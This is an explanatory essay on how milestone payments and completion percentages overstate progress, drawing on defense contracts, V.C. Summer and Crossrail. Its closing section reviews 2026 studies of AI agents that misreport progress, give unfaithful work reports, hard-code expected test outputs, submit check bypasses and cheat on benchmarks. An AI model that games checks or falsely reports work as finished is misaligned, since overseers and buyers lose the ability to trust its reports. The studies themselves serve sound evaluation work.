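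The F-35 program also ran short of reserve funds. In late 2007 Pentagon officials approved a plan to replenish them by cutting test aircraft and test flights, which GAO called risky. The Project On Government Oversight blames the cuts on improper use of reserves. Misuse would drain a reserve, but so would ordinary technical problems, and the published findings do not separate the two. The program gave up some of its ability to find faults to stay within its current cost and schedule estimates.

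### Do reported indices predict the final cost?

If the baseline stays the same, false credit can raise the CPI only temporarily. By the end of a project, all the work has earned its full budget, so the final CPI is the total budget divided by the actual cost. A contractor that inflated its early credit must therefore report a falling CPI later, so studies of CPI stability are a rough test for lasting inflation of earned value.

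Christensen cites a finding that the CPI moved by no more than 10 percent after the 20 percent completion point. This rules out very large early inflation on the contracts studied, but still allows substantial inflation. In the $100 million example, the CPI is 0.83 with the empty documents and ends at 0.75, a fall of exactly 10 percent. If a contractor inflated its credit by the same proportion at the 20 percent point, its forecast would be $13 million too low, and its CPI would still count as stable.

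The mostly downward drift in those contracts is consistent with early inflation of earned value, but also with front-loaded budgets and with work that gets harder once assembly and testing begin. Christensen and Templin's study of 1990s contracts also showed that the drift does not appear everywhere.

The cumulative CPI is stable partly because it averages in all the work already done. If a project is 80 percent complete with a CPI of 0.75, and efficiency on the remaining work falls to 0.50, the final CPI is 0.68, only 9 percent lower. Stability from the 20 percent point is more impressive, since most of the spending is still to come. A project at that point with the same CPI would have to do the remaining 80 percent of the work at an efficiency of at least 0.66 to stay within the 10 percent range.

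Resetting a contract's baseline weakens the test further because it erases the old overrun from the index. A study that included such contracts without restating their figures would overstate the index's stability. A sample of completed contracts also leaves out canceled programs, such as the A-12, which may have had the worst forecasts.

A poor CPI early in a project is therefore a strong warning to a buyer, because contractors have little reason to make themselves look worse. A good early CPI is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that the difficult packages have not started.

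### Intent, optimism and bad rules

The Lockheed finding is the best evidence of deliberate manipulation among these cases. An engineer can overestimate progress by accident, but reserve enters an overrun package only if someone moves it there. The published findings do not establish who moved it or whether they meant to mislead the government. Managers may properly spend reserve on unforeseen work, and a manager under pressure could persuade himself that an overrun was really new work.

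Award fees based on the CPI give contractors a motive to inflate it. Majerowicz and Tiffany show how a contractor could do so, but their example is invented and does not document an actual case.

Much of the frigate record is consistent with simple optimism. The shipyard expected to close 47 difficult documents in six months. In July 2023, program officials called the structural design highly mature while most of its supporting documents were incomplete. The Navy underestimated what it would take to adapt a foreign ship. These people may have believed what they said, but the program officials also had an incentive to believe it because their program depended on a finished design.

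The empty frigate documents are better evidence of a response to a bad rule than of optimism, because whoever sent a file without any design content presumably knew what was missing. The contract set deadlines for submission, and the shipyard submitted something. This explanation comes from Navy officials, who had their own reasons to blame the shipyard, but it does not require the shipyard to have deceived anyone about progress. The Navy's engineers could see that the documents were empty, and the Navy still gave the shipyard half credit for them.

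## Milestone payments and claims of completion in defense and infrastructure

The Navy gave the frigate's builder credit for documents that contained no design. On other defense contracts, the Pentagon has agreed to pay when a month ended or a meeting took place. The most detailed account of this practice is the DoD Inspector General's *Award and Administration of Performance-Based Payments in DoD Contracts* (2013). The auditors chose a nonrandom sample of 60 contracts from 770 and examined all 2,356 payment events in them, worth $13.2 billion. They judged 1,807 inappropriate.

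| What triggered the payment | Events | Contracts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end of a month or another period | 1,415 | 18 | $10,852 million |
| Placing purchase orders | 274 | 44 | $645 million |
| Kickoff meetings, post-award conferences and starts of tasks | 216 | 27 | $420 million |
| Government acceptance of finished goods | 67 | 9 | $18 million |
| All inappropriate events | 1,807 | 57 | $11,390 million |

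The rows add up to more than the total because some events had more than one fault. About 95 percent of the money was for the passage of time, all of it in 18 contracts. One of them, for new Apache helicopters for Taiwan, had 42 events worth $187.6 million, and the contractor completed each by finishing a month's effort, regardless of what it achieved. Contracting staff told the auditors that they paid monthly because the contractor had costs every month, which is the reasoning behind progress payments rather than performance-based ones.

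Placing purchase orders takes some work but delivers nothing to the buyer. A contract for mine-resistant vehicles assigned $27.3 million, nearly 44 percent of its value, to placing orders for materials. If the contractor had defaulted at that point, the government could not have seized the materials, because the contractor did not have them yet. An air-to-air missile contract tied $137.8 million, or 29 percent of its performance-based payments, to 11 post-award reviews.

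The auditors attributed these schedules to officials accepting what contractors proposed. Contractors drafted the first schedule on 50 of the 60 contracts, and officials often approved it with little or no investigation. On 42 contracts, officials did not ask for a spending forecast or any independent estimate to check the values. Of the 87 officials the auditors interviewed, 63 had no specific training in this kind of payment.

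Many schedules also did not define success. For six events, one contract required no proof beyond the contractor's own certificate. On another contract, a government official asked to see parts that the contractor said it had in stock. The contractor refused because the schedule required only documents. It allowed an inspection after the official took the matter to senior managers. The inspection found that several events did not meet the criteria and that some hardware was suspect. The official withheld approval until the contractor resolved the problem.

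The auditors praised a tactical flight trainer contract that tied most payments to engineering events such as design reviews and stages of completion. To pass the first review, the contractor needed the government's written agreement that its technical approach covered every requirement. It also had to convince the government that it had dealt with the risks and had enough staff. Such a review still depends on the reviewers, and the Navy had approved doubtful milestones on the A-12, but the flight trainer contract at least required approval from officials who could withhold it.

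The audit found weak milestones and front-loaded payments, but not fraud. The front-loading could be substantial. One contractor's payment request would have brought its total payments to $1.848 billion when its costs were $1.601 billion. That is $247 million more than its costs, although federal rules call for contractors to put some of their own money at risk.

Paying early cost the government relatively little in interest. The auditors calculated carrying costs of $28.8 million on the $7.5 billion paid so far, or about 0.4 percent, at a time when the Treasury's rate was 1 percent. The loss of leverage is harder to measure: a buyer who has already paid for a month because the month ended can't withhold that payment if the work was poor.

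### How common were weak milestones?

Ten years earlier, the DoD Inspector General's *Administration of Performance-Based Payments Made to Defense Contractors* (2003) had found similar problems. It reviewed 67 contracts and found poorly defined payment schedules in 43. Of the $5.5 billion in performance-based payments on those 43, $4.1 billion lacked adequate evidence that it was for demonstrated performance. On eight contracts, contractors received a total of $34.4 million simply for winning the award, which the rules forbid. One contractor received $11.3 million when it won an order for aircraft radars.

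Most of the faults in 2003 were omissions. Twenty-four contracts did not properly describe the events or what would count as completing them, and 35 did not say which events depended on earlier ones. These omissions make it easier to collect money for poor work, but they are not evidence that anyone did so.

The Pentagon objected that many of these contracts predated its guidance, and ran its own review of newer ones. That review, *DoD Internal Assessment of Performance Based Payments* (2005), used a statistical sample and found far fewer problems. Ten percent of contracts had an event that required no meaningful effort, such as attending a kickoff meeting or sending out the minutes. Four percent paid for the passage of time. Six percent had payments out of proportion to the work, including a contract that paid 40 percent of the price for a bill of materials and another 20 percent when assembly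 began.

In the 2013 audit, by contrast, 95 percent of the contracts had at least one inappropriate event. Part of the gap comes from stricter standards. The 2013 auditors treated issuing a purchase order as equivalent to signing a contract, and the rules don't allow contract signing as a payment event. But the Pentagon's draft guidance at the time allowed purchase orders early in a schedule if nothing more meaningful was available. The auditors also conceded that the rules did not explicitly prohibit kickoff meetings.

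Different standards cannot fully explain the gap between the two reviews, because both counted paying for the passage of time as a fault. The 2013 audit found this in 30 percent of its contracts and the 2005 review in 4 percent. The auditors chose military sites partly by how much the sites paid out, so large contracts probably influenced their results more. The 2005 reviewers worked for the department whose policy they were assessing, and their task included finding ways to use milestone payments more often. Their sample is still the better guide to a typical contract of its time. The 2013 audit covered more than a quarter of the money paid on the contracts it chose from, so its findings matter even if they were not typical.

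### Fees for good conduct

Award fees raise a related problem, because officials rate a contractor every few months, long before anyone knows how the program will turn out. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) used a random sample of 93 contracts with award or incentive fees to estimate what the Pentagon had paid on 597 such contracts. It found that the Pentagon had paid about $8 billion in award fees regardless of how the programs performed, with the typical contractor receiving 90 percent of the fee available. About half of the award-fee contracts gave the contractor at least a second chance at fees it had failed to earn or that officials had deferred, worth an estimated $669 million in total.

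The ratings often covered things like how well managers responded to feedback, the quality of proposals and whether data arrived on time, so a contractor could do well on them while the aircraft ran late and over budget. That does not prove the contractor gamed the rating. GAO acknowledged that the Pentagon's own decisions also cause delays and overruns, and a firm can do good work on a badly planned program.

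Tying the fee more closely to results did not guarantee success either. About half of 27 contracts with incentive fees, which usually depend on cost, had missed or were expected to miss their target price.

By 2009 the government had issued new guidance, and GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2009) reported better practices, though agencies did not apply them consistently. The latest audit, the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Oversight of Cost-Plus-Award-Fee Contracts* (2024), was more favorable. It concluded that officials had generally justified the fees on the 27 contracts it examined, except on three, where the errors came to at least $2.85 million.

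The 2024 auditors checked whether officials had followed the rules, not whether the programs had succeeded, so their result does not overturn GAO's finding. They also found that the Pentagon lacked accurate records of its award-fee contracts or the fees it had paid on them, so it could not make informed decisions about whether the fees worked.

### Moving the price onto early work

A contractor can front-load payments without weakening a single milestone. Road builders often bid a separate price for each type of work, and the state pays for each as they finish it. If the state compares only the totals, a bidder can raise the prices of early items and lower the prices of later ones. This is called an unbalanced bid. The figures here are invented:

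| Item, in order of work | Balanced bid | Unbalanced bid |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the site | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Earthworks | $3.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Paving | $5.0 million | $3.5 million |
| Signs and barriers | $1.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Total | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |

Both bids cost the state $10 million. But once the earthworks are finished, the contractor with the unbalanced bid has received $6 million for work worth $4 million. If the contractor would otherwise borrow that extra $2 million for a year at 8 percent, it saves $160,000 in interest. If the contractor goes bankrupt then, the state has $4 million left to pay for $6 million of work. An inspector on the site would find nothing wrong, because every claim of completion is true.

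Another version raises the final price. Suppose the state's engineers expect 100,000 cubic meters of digging and 50,000 tons of gravel. Fair prices are $20 per cubic meter and $40 per ton, so a fair bid is $4 million. One bidder has studied the ground and expects 150,000 cubic meters of digging. It bids $30 for digging and $20 for gravel, which also comes to $4 million on the state's estimates. If the bidder is right, the state pays $5.5 million, compared with $5 million at fair prices.

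High early prices can be legitimate, because a builder has to bring in machinery and buy insurance before laying any road. Someone who suspects an unbalanced bid has to compare each item's price with what that item should cost.

### V.C. Summer: 64 percent complete

In 2008 two South Carolina utilities, SCE&G and the state-owned Santee Cooper, ordered two nuclear reactors for the V.C. Summer power station at an estimated cost of $9.8 billion. Westinghouse led the group of companies that would design and build them. In July 2017, after $9 billion of spending, the utilities gave up on both reactors. That spring, as Nuclear Street's *V.C. Summer Expansion Project 64.1 Percent Complete* (2017) reported, SCE&G had given its regulator these figures:

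| Phase | Share complete |
|---|---|
| Engineering | 96% |
| Procurement | 88.2% |
| Construction | 34.3% |
| Startup | 8.6% |
| Whole project | 64.1% |

Each figure may have been correct by its own definition. But the overall figure of 64.1 percent combined drawings and purchases with building work, and only about a third of the building work was done. A simple average of the four phases would be 57 percent, so the overall figure must have been weighted toward the phases that were furthest along.

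The high figures for engineering and procurement were also less reassuring than they looked. In 2015 the owners hired the engineering company Bechtel to assess the project. According to Bechtel's *V.C. Summer Nuclear Generating Station Units 2 & 3 Project Assessment Report* (2016), Westinghouse reported that its design was 94.3 percent complete in September 2015, and its partner CB&I reported 82.5 percent for its own. Bechtel found that 15 to 18 months of detailed design work remained, and more than 1,000 drawings were on hold. Westinghouse counted a design as complete once it was certified or issued for purchasing and construction, but builders often could not build what the drawings specified.

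Equipment had arrived long before the site was ready. Some of it needed new maintenance instructions because suppliers had planned for much shorter storage. Bechtel could not tell whether any had deteriorated or whether the warranties still held. According to Bechtel, the inventory managed by CB&I's purchasing staff was 48 percent accurate, and staff sometimes reordered material because they did not know whether they already had it. Project staff estimated that 20 to 30 percent of the delivered pipe sections needed rework after design changes.

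Payment terms can encourage deliveries like these. In slides on lessons from recent nuclear projects, Talabi (2025) describes equipment that was contractually due for delivery in 2012 but that builders did not install until 2014. Delivery was a payment milestone, and the supplier would owe damages if it delivered late. The supplier therefore had good reason to deliver on time, whether or not the site could use the equipment.

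The most visible sign of progress, the placement of a large prefabricated section known as CA20, may have been the least informative. Managers had it set in place inside one of the buildings in May 2014, when as much as half of the work on it was unfinished. Crews were still completing it there seventeen months later, although the job would have been easier and cheaper in the assembly hall.

It is unclear whether setting the section in place released a payment. The published version of the 2008 *Engineering, Procurement and Construction Agreement* has a clause on milestone payments but omits some of the price and payment terms. Bechtel's team did not see the commercial terms either. The managers may have wanted the money, or they may have thought moving the section early would save time.

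Other measures showed clear signs of trouble. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, later sued SCE&G, its parent company SCANA and two executives. The SEC's *Complaint* (2020) describes one measure that compared hours worked with hours planned. In February 2015, each planned hour of work was taking 2.37 hours, an efficiency of 0.42. The new schedule assumed 1.15 hours, an efficiency of 0.87, which the project had never reached. The gap was 45 percentage points, and GAO's rule of thumb from the first section treats a gap of more than five as too optimistic.

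In April 2015 SCANA's nuclear staff wrote in a memo that workers had completed less than 8 percent of the direct construction work in two years and would have to do 84 percent in the next four and a half, almost five times the pace. According to the SEC, an executive told investors two days after receiving the memo that the company fully expected to have the reactors finished by June 2019 and June 2020.

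The reactors had to be running by January 1, 2021, to qualify for $1.4 billion in federal tax credits. The SEC alleged that SCANA's managers knew the project was not viable without the money. Customers were already paying higher electricity rates to help finance construction. In October 2015, Bechtel told the executives that, at best, the first reactor would be ready between December 2020 and August 2021, and the second no earlier than June 2022. A revised contract that month moved the official dates by only 60 days.

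The SEC also accused SCANA of fraud and later announced a proposed settlement with a $25 million penalty and the return of $112.5 million plus interest (SEC, 2020). The alleged deception concerned what the owner told investors and its regulator about the schedule, not a contractor's false claims for payment. The public could not easily compare those statements with an outside assessment until South Carolina's governor released Bechtel's report in September 2017. Santee Cooper's lawyers still objected to its release, according to World Nuclear News' *US governor releases report on VC Summer flaws*.

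Anyone could have seen from the construction figures alone that completion was far off. If the two figures measured the same thing, construction went from about 15 percent complete in early 2015 to 34.3 percent in spring 2017. At that pace, the rest would have taken almost seven years. Construction might have sped up as more areas opened to workers, but it would have had to go almost twice as fast to meet the tax deadline.

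### Crossrail and the last few percent

London's Crossrail, now the Elizabeth line, shows that a completion percentage can be misleading even when most of the building work is finished. The railway was due to open in December 2018, and that year its builders described it as more than 90 percent complete. In August 2018 they announced a delay, and the central section opened in May 2022.

By 2018 the tunnels had long been finished. Much of the remaining work was fitting out stations and making the trains, signals and station systems operate together. Such work adds little to a completion percentage based on cost or quantities, but it can take a long time because engineers often cannot test one system until another is ready. Suppose the last 7 percent of a project's budget pays for three tests that must run one after another and take eight months each. When only those tests remain, the project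 is 93 percent complete by cost but still two years from opening.

Britain's National Audit Office blamed the delay partly on a compressed schedule and the lack of a realistic plan. The completion percentage made those problems easy to overlook, though it did not cause them. Passengers could have better judged when to expect a train from a list of the remaining tests, in the order they had to happen.

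### Soviet building sites

Soviet construction had similar problems, even though it had no private contractors or shareholders. Planners judged building organizations, known as trusts, largely by the value of the work they carried out, including materials. Foundations and frames consumed a lot of concrete and steel, so they added to that value quickly. Wiring, plastering and adjusting machinery took many hours and added much less.

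A construction trust might need another 1 million rubles of work to meet its annual plan. It could pour foundations for a new factory, which would take its crews one month, or finish an old factory, which would take four. The country needs the finished factory, but the trust would meet its plan sooner by starting the new one. Across thousands of sites, choices like this helped leave a large stock of half-built projects. Ministries also contributed by starting new projects, because a project already under way had a stronger claim on future budgets.

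In July 1979 the Soviet leadership ordered customers to pay construction trusts only for completed projects or completed stages, with the trusts relying on bank credit until then. This should have removed the reward for starting new work instead of finishing existing projects, but unfinished construction remained a chronic problem through the 1980s.

That is weak evidence against paying for completed work. The authorities introduced the change slowly and incompletely, and paying by stages restored some of the old incentive. Trusts also depended on deliveries they did not control, so a trust that wanted to finish a factory could still be left waiting for pipes. A trust that ran up debts did not face bankruptcy, as a private builder would. Paying on completion gives a builder a reason to finish, but it works only if the builder can get what it needs and suffers when it fails.

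### Ajax: ready for service

Sometimes a government completes a milestone simply by declaring it complete. Britain ordered 589 Ajax armored vehicles for its army in 2014. The program ran years late, and the army halted trials after noise and vibration harmed crews. In early November 2025 the government announced that Ajax had reached initial operating capability, the milestone at which a force has enough of the equipment, and enough trained people, to begin using it on operations.

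Later that month, within weeks of the announcement that the vehicle was ready, about 30 soldiers reported symptoms linked to noise and vibration after an exercise in the vehicles, and the army paused their use. The same hazard had stopped the trials years before. This does not prove that officials made the declaration in bad faith, since they may have believed that earlier changes had solved the problem.

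## What AI agents do when their intermediate work is judged

Like the officials who declared Ajax ready, an agent can report a milestone as complete when it is not. People overseeing a long run cannot read every action, so they may have to rely mostly on these reports. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined 17 widely used software frameworks for running agents and found that in 13 of them, a signal from the model determines when the run stops. In one of their test runs, the agent declared the job done when the customer's connection speed was 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200.

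Most studies of this behavior test models after training, so they show how agents already behave. Only a few look at what models learn when they are rewarded for milestones during training.

### Reports during the work

Wang and colleagues had agents work the support line of a simulated phone company, talking to a simulated customer and using software tools to fix faults. The agents had to end each message to the customer with a tag naming the stage of the job: gathering information, ready to act, partway through the work, or finished.

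To find the true stage, a program replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the phone system and checked the result. It did this before reading the agent's tag. The program could not distinguish the first two stages, so it accepted either tag until the agent changed something. If the agent had changed something but the job was not finished, the correct tag was "partway through". The job counted as finished if it passed the benchmark's own tests, such as whether the connection was now fast enough, and some jobs also required the agent to transfer the customer to a human.

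The table gives the share of correct tags at each stage.

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

The two older models were nearly always wrong while work was under way. GPT-6 Astra was always right during that stage but missed about half of the completions. Claude Opus 5 was similarly more accurate partway through, at 94.7 percent correct, than at the end, at 63.6 percent. Four other models usually left out the tag.

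GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a format for structured data, so the original scoring program rejected all of its tags and scored it zero at every stage. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol after a second program removed the wrapper. An overseer whose software required the exact format would have learned nothing from GPT-6 Astra's reports. The models in the table ran with little or no reasoning before each reply, so they might do better at their normal settings.

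Most of the errors understated progress. Among the five models that did worst partway through, 82 to 90 percent of the wrong tags named a stage the agent had already passed, and 10 to 18 percent marked completion too early. On finished jobs, every wrong tag from GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 named an earlier stage.

Some of those late errors may depend on how "finished" is defined. GPT-6 Astra never tagged a job as finished when it had transferred the customer to a human, or when the customer had not yet written something like "thanks" or "it works". Those two situations account for 60 of its 70 errors on finished jobs. A support manager might well prefer an agent that waits for the customer to confirm the repair.

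The agents gained nothing from a favorable tag, so these results show how often agents misreport progress without a reason to. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues took away the tool needed for the remaining step and told the agent that another system was responsible for that step. The job was no closer to completion, but the share of false completion reports rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent across nine models. The agents may have meant that their own part was finished, but an owner who saw only the word "completed" would still be misled. This could happen often on multi-week jobs that depend on other people and systems.

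### Reports after the work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared a sample of 435 reports that agents gave of their work with the record of what each agent had done. The reports came from real conversations with software developers who worked on public projects and had agreed to log their sessions. In 162 reports, or 37 percent, the record contradicted or did not support at least one claim. Fifty-seven reports had three or more such claims.

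Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3 percent overstated what the work had achieved. The rest misreported a number or a test result, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. Users are probably more likely to object when something the agent said works does not, so overstatement may be less common among unchallenged errors.

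In one case, a developer asked an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request had not changed. In another case, an agent reported that a repaired service was running and healthy, but the health check it relied on had run on the previous version. Both agents had done real work and had real evidence, but the evidence did not establish what they claimed.

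After a user objected, fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, though half of the cases took less than 5.6 minutes. Fixing it could take much more work on a month-long project if nobody objects and later work builds on the false claim.

These coding reports erred toward optimism, while the support agents' tags mostly erred toward pessimism. This may be because a support agent had to choose one of four labels, whereas a coding agent had to describe what it had accomplished in its own words, which left more room to claim too much. Neither study shows that agents misreport in order to gain something, but a buyer who released payments based on the coding agents' reports would sometimes pay for work that had not been delivered.

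### Passing the visible tests

An overseer can give the agent a set of tests to pass instead of relying on reports. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tests reveal about the finished software. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small tool for reading data files, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version, to an operating system core with about 110,000.

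Each task came with a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent could see and run the first set, which checked features one at a time. The second set was hidden and tested those features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group records, while a hidden test would do both in one query. The specification required the features to work together, so a correct program would pass both sets. The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

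Agents usually passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organized its attempts. The largest gaps appeared on the largest programs. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, and found that it rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size (28 in the paper's summary).

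That prediction would be rough, because code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Only eight tasks had reference programs of 25,000 lines or more, and one of those had just 11 hidden tests, so a single test could move its score by nine points. The results are stronger evidence that large programs can have very large gaps than they are for any particular slope.

Giving agents more time did not reliably close the gap. In an earlier study included in the *SpecBench* paper, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The agents could measure each program's speed on its own, and the researchers then tested it as part of a full workload. After 10 steps, the share of programs that improved on their own was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share that improved in the full workload, and after 100 steps it was 57.8 points higher.

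### Gaming or failed integration?

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two test scores a "reward hacking gap", but a gap can arise in several ways. On the task of writing a C compiler, one agent clearly gamed the tests by storing the expected results for the visible test programs and looking them up instead of compiling anything. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

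The researchers' method of choosing between attempts made the gaming worse. In each run, a search program compared the visible scores of successive versions of the software and chose which to develop further. The run that produced the fake compiler had earlier produced a genuine one that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program chose the fake because its visible score was higher. Selection by milestone score rewarded gaming even though no training took place.

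Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping records could not find columns created by the code for joining tables. As in the earlier example of a half-built program, the test scores cannot show whether the agent gamed the tests by skipping integration that no visible test required, or tried to integrate the features and failed.

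One way to separate motive from ability is to make the combined tests visible, since an agent that skipped integration only because it was untested should then do the work. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on one database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. The database agents could apparently combine the features once they had a test for it, while the compiler agents struggled to satisfy all the tests at once. Models that did worse on a general knowledge test also had larger gaps despite similar visible scores, which also suggests that much of the problem is a lack of ability.

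Even with careful human supervision, an agent's code can do worse on hidden tests than on visible ones. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human guidance, using a different set of more than 900 test programs. It passed 97.8 percent of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for one group of autonomous agents was 55 points. Almost all of the compiler's failures came from accepting faulty programs that it should have rejected. Nobody had noticed this because the tests used to develop it contained only valid programs.

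The *SpecBench* gap is therefore a good measure of how far visible tests overstate software quality, but not of how often agents game them. A buyer needs to know about the overstatement whatever its cause, and the remedy depends on what caused it. A stricter test can stop an agent from skipping work it is able to do, but it can't make an agent do work beyond its ability.

### Shortcuts on weeks of human work

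Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, looked for gaming directly by examining what agents did during each run. Their 20 tasks included rebuilding a web service and rewriting a large program in another language. They estimated that each task would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, or one to ten working weeks. The agents had only 2 to 10 hours, so the tasks involved a lot of work but the runs did not last for weeks.

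Most tasks gave the agent some visible checks and kept stricter ones for the end. Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Each combination attempted every task five times, for 1,300 runs in total. A language model helped examine the record of each run for attempts to get around the checks.

The audit found at least one such action in 13.8 percent of runs. In 10.2 percent, the agent submitted work that clearly attempted to bypass the final check. The benchmark's defenses caught all 132 of these submissions and gave them no reward. This is encouraging, but it covers only the exploits that the audit identified. An exploit that fooled both the final check and the audit would have looked like an honest success, so Desai and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds.

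The rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26 percent of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5 percent. The harness also seemed to matter. In a separate analysis of failed runs, GPT-5.5 had tried to game the task in 57 percent of its failures with one harness and 24 percent with another. A buyer who knows only which model an agent uses may therefore predict its behavior poorly.

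Shortcuts could save a lot of effort, since attempted exploits used between 5 and 45 percent as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as honest runs on the same task. Difficulty may also push agents toward shortcuts. One agent worked on a compiler for about 500 steps, then gave up on some of the required features and wrote code that produced the expected answers to visible tests. This single run cannot show how often agents take shortcuts because they are stuck. A contractor with a difficult engine room to finish by a deadline faces a similar temptation.

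Gaming was not the main reason that agents failed. Desai and colleagues classified 526 failures on ten of the tasks:

| Main cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The software was wrong or did not work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| The agent tried to game the task | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped early | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its own work badly | 4.0% |

One agent stopped early and submitted its compiler as final, knowing that it had passed only 778 of the 780 visible tests. It received no credit because the task required it to pass all of them. A supervisor told that 99.7 percent of the tests had passed would have had little reason to worry.

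### Newer models

More recent models still complete a much larger share of steps than of whole tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested nine models on software tasks in which each step builds on the agent's earlier code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8 percent of the steps but solving only 18.5 percent of the tasks. A buyer who paid an equal share of the price for each successful step would have spent 57 percent of the total price, even though fewer than one in five tasks were solved.

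*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) found a similar pattern on 77 long tasks with credit for partial progress. GPT-6 Astra had the best result, solving 48.1 percent of the tasks. For several weaker models, the average progress score was 0.2 to 0.5 higher than the share of tasks solved. These agents may have earned all their partial credit honestly. Like the completion figures for the V.C. Summer reactors, their scores can be accurate and still make the work look closer to completion than it is.

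The evidence on gaming by newer models points in two directions. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 runs that had passed their final check. They work at Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repairs to real software projects, they counted the share of passed tasks on which the agent had cheated at least once:

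| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

In many of the violations, the model found an existing solution in the project's history instead of working one out. The comparison is imperfect because the models did not all have the same access to that history or to the internet. A model that stops cheating on a task may also fail it, which removes the task from the count of passes. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. But this explains little of the improvement, because the cheating rate still fell from 67 to 11 percent on the 36 tasks that both models passed.

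How often a model cheats seems to depend as much on its opportunities as on the model itself. Opus 4.7, which almost never submitted a bypass in *SWE-Marathon*, cheated on about a quarter of the tasks it passed here. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that *SWE-Marathon* had fewer tempting shortcuts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Fable 5 cheated on only 1.5 percent of the tasks it passed and Fable 5.1 on 3 percent. A low cheating rate on one test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on a project with different opportunities to cheat.

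Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Snorkel AI (2026), a data company, looked for signs that models recognized they were being tested on 50 software tasks. It found them in 49 percent of runs by Fable 5, 16.7 percent by Opus 4.8 and 2 percent by GPT-5.5. Agents that recognized the test also tended to look for ways to game it, often by searching for an existing solution. If they treat a test as a puzzle with a hidden answer, tests could overstate how much they cheat on ordinary work. Other models might behave better during tests because they suspect that someone is watching. Developers and evaluators reported unauthorized actions on real systems in 2026, so the risk is not confined to simulations.

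An overseer who reads the record of a run may still miss the gaming in it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) collected 169 long runs in which GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 worked on machine learning research, to test programs that detect gaming. The median run contained 264 commands and more than a million characters of text, but only one command that gamed the task. Someone who read a random tenth of the commands in such a run would have a 90 percent chance of missing it.

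### What happens when milestones become training rewards

None of these tests shows what a model would learn if its developer rewarded milestones throughout training. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, did train models this way, with precautions against gaming. They built each task backward from a complete, correct solution that the agent could not see. In one task, a program damages a clean set of retail records and the agent has to repair them. Because the researchers know the correct state at every stage, they can measure progress without a human or a learned judge.

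Each agent run earned:

reward = 1 if the submitted work passes the final check + 0.25 × progress at the end

Progress runs from 0 to 1. A later stage earns no more credit than the least complete stage it depends on, so an agent cannot collect points for a polished summary of broken data. Progress also falls if the agent destroys finished work. An agent that gains 0.4 by repairing records, then damages them and repairs them again, ends with a total gain of 0.4, not 0.8. Before using a task, the researchers tried 14 ways of gaming its progress score and required every one to earn zero.

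A fully successful run earned a reward of 1.25, while a failed one could earn at most 0.25. That small reward lets the training algorithm compare attempts at a task even when all of them fail.

The trained models completed more tasks. With five attempts, a model with 27 billion parameters had a success rate of 0.28 on one set of computing and mathematics tasks, 65 percent higher than before training. Its success rate on a single attempt rose by 150 percent on a subset of Terminal-Bench 4.0, which the training did not target. These tests counted finished tasks, so the model had learned more than how to collect partial credit. The gains are relative to the original model, so they combine the effects of the milestone reward and practice on more than a thousand new tasks.

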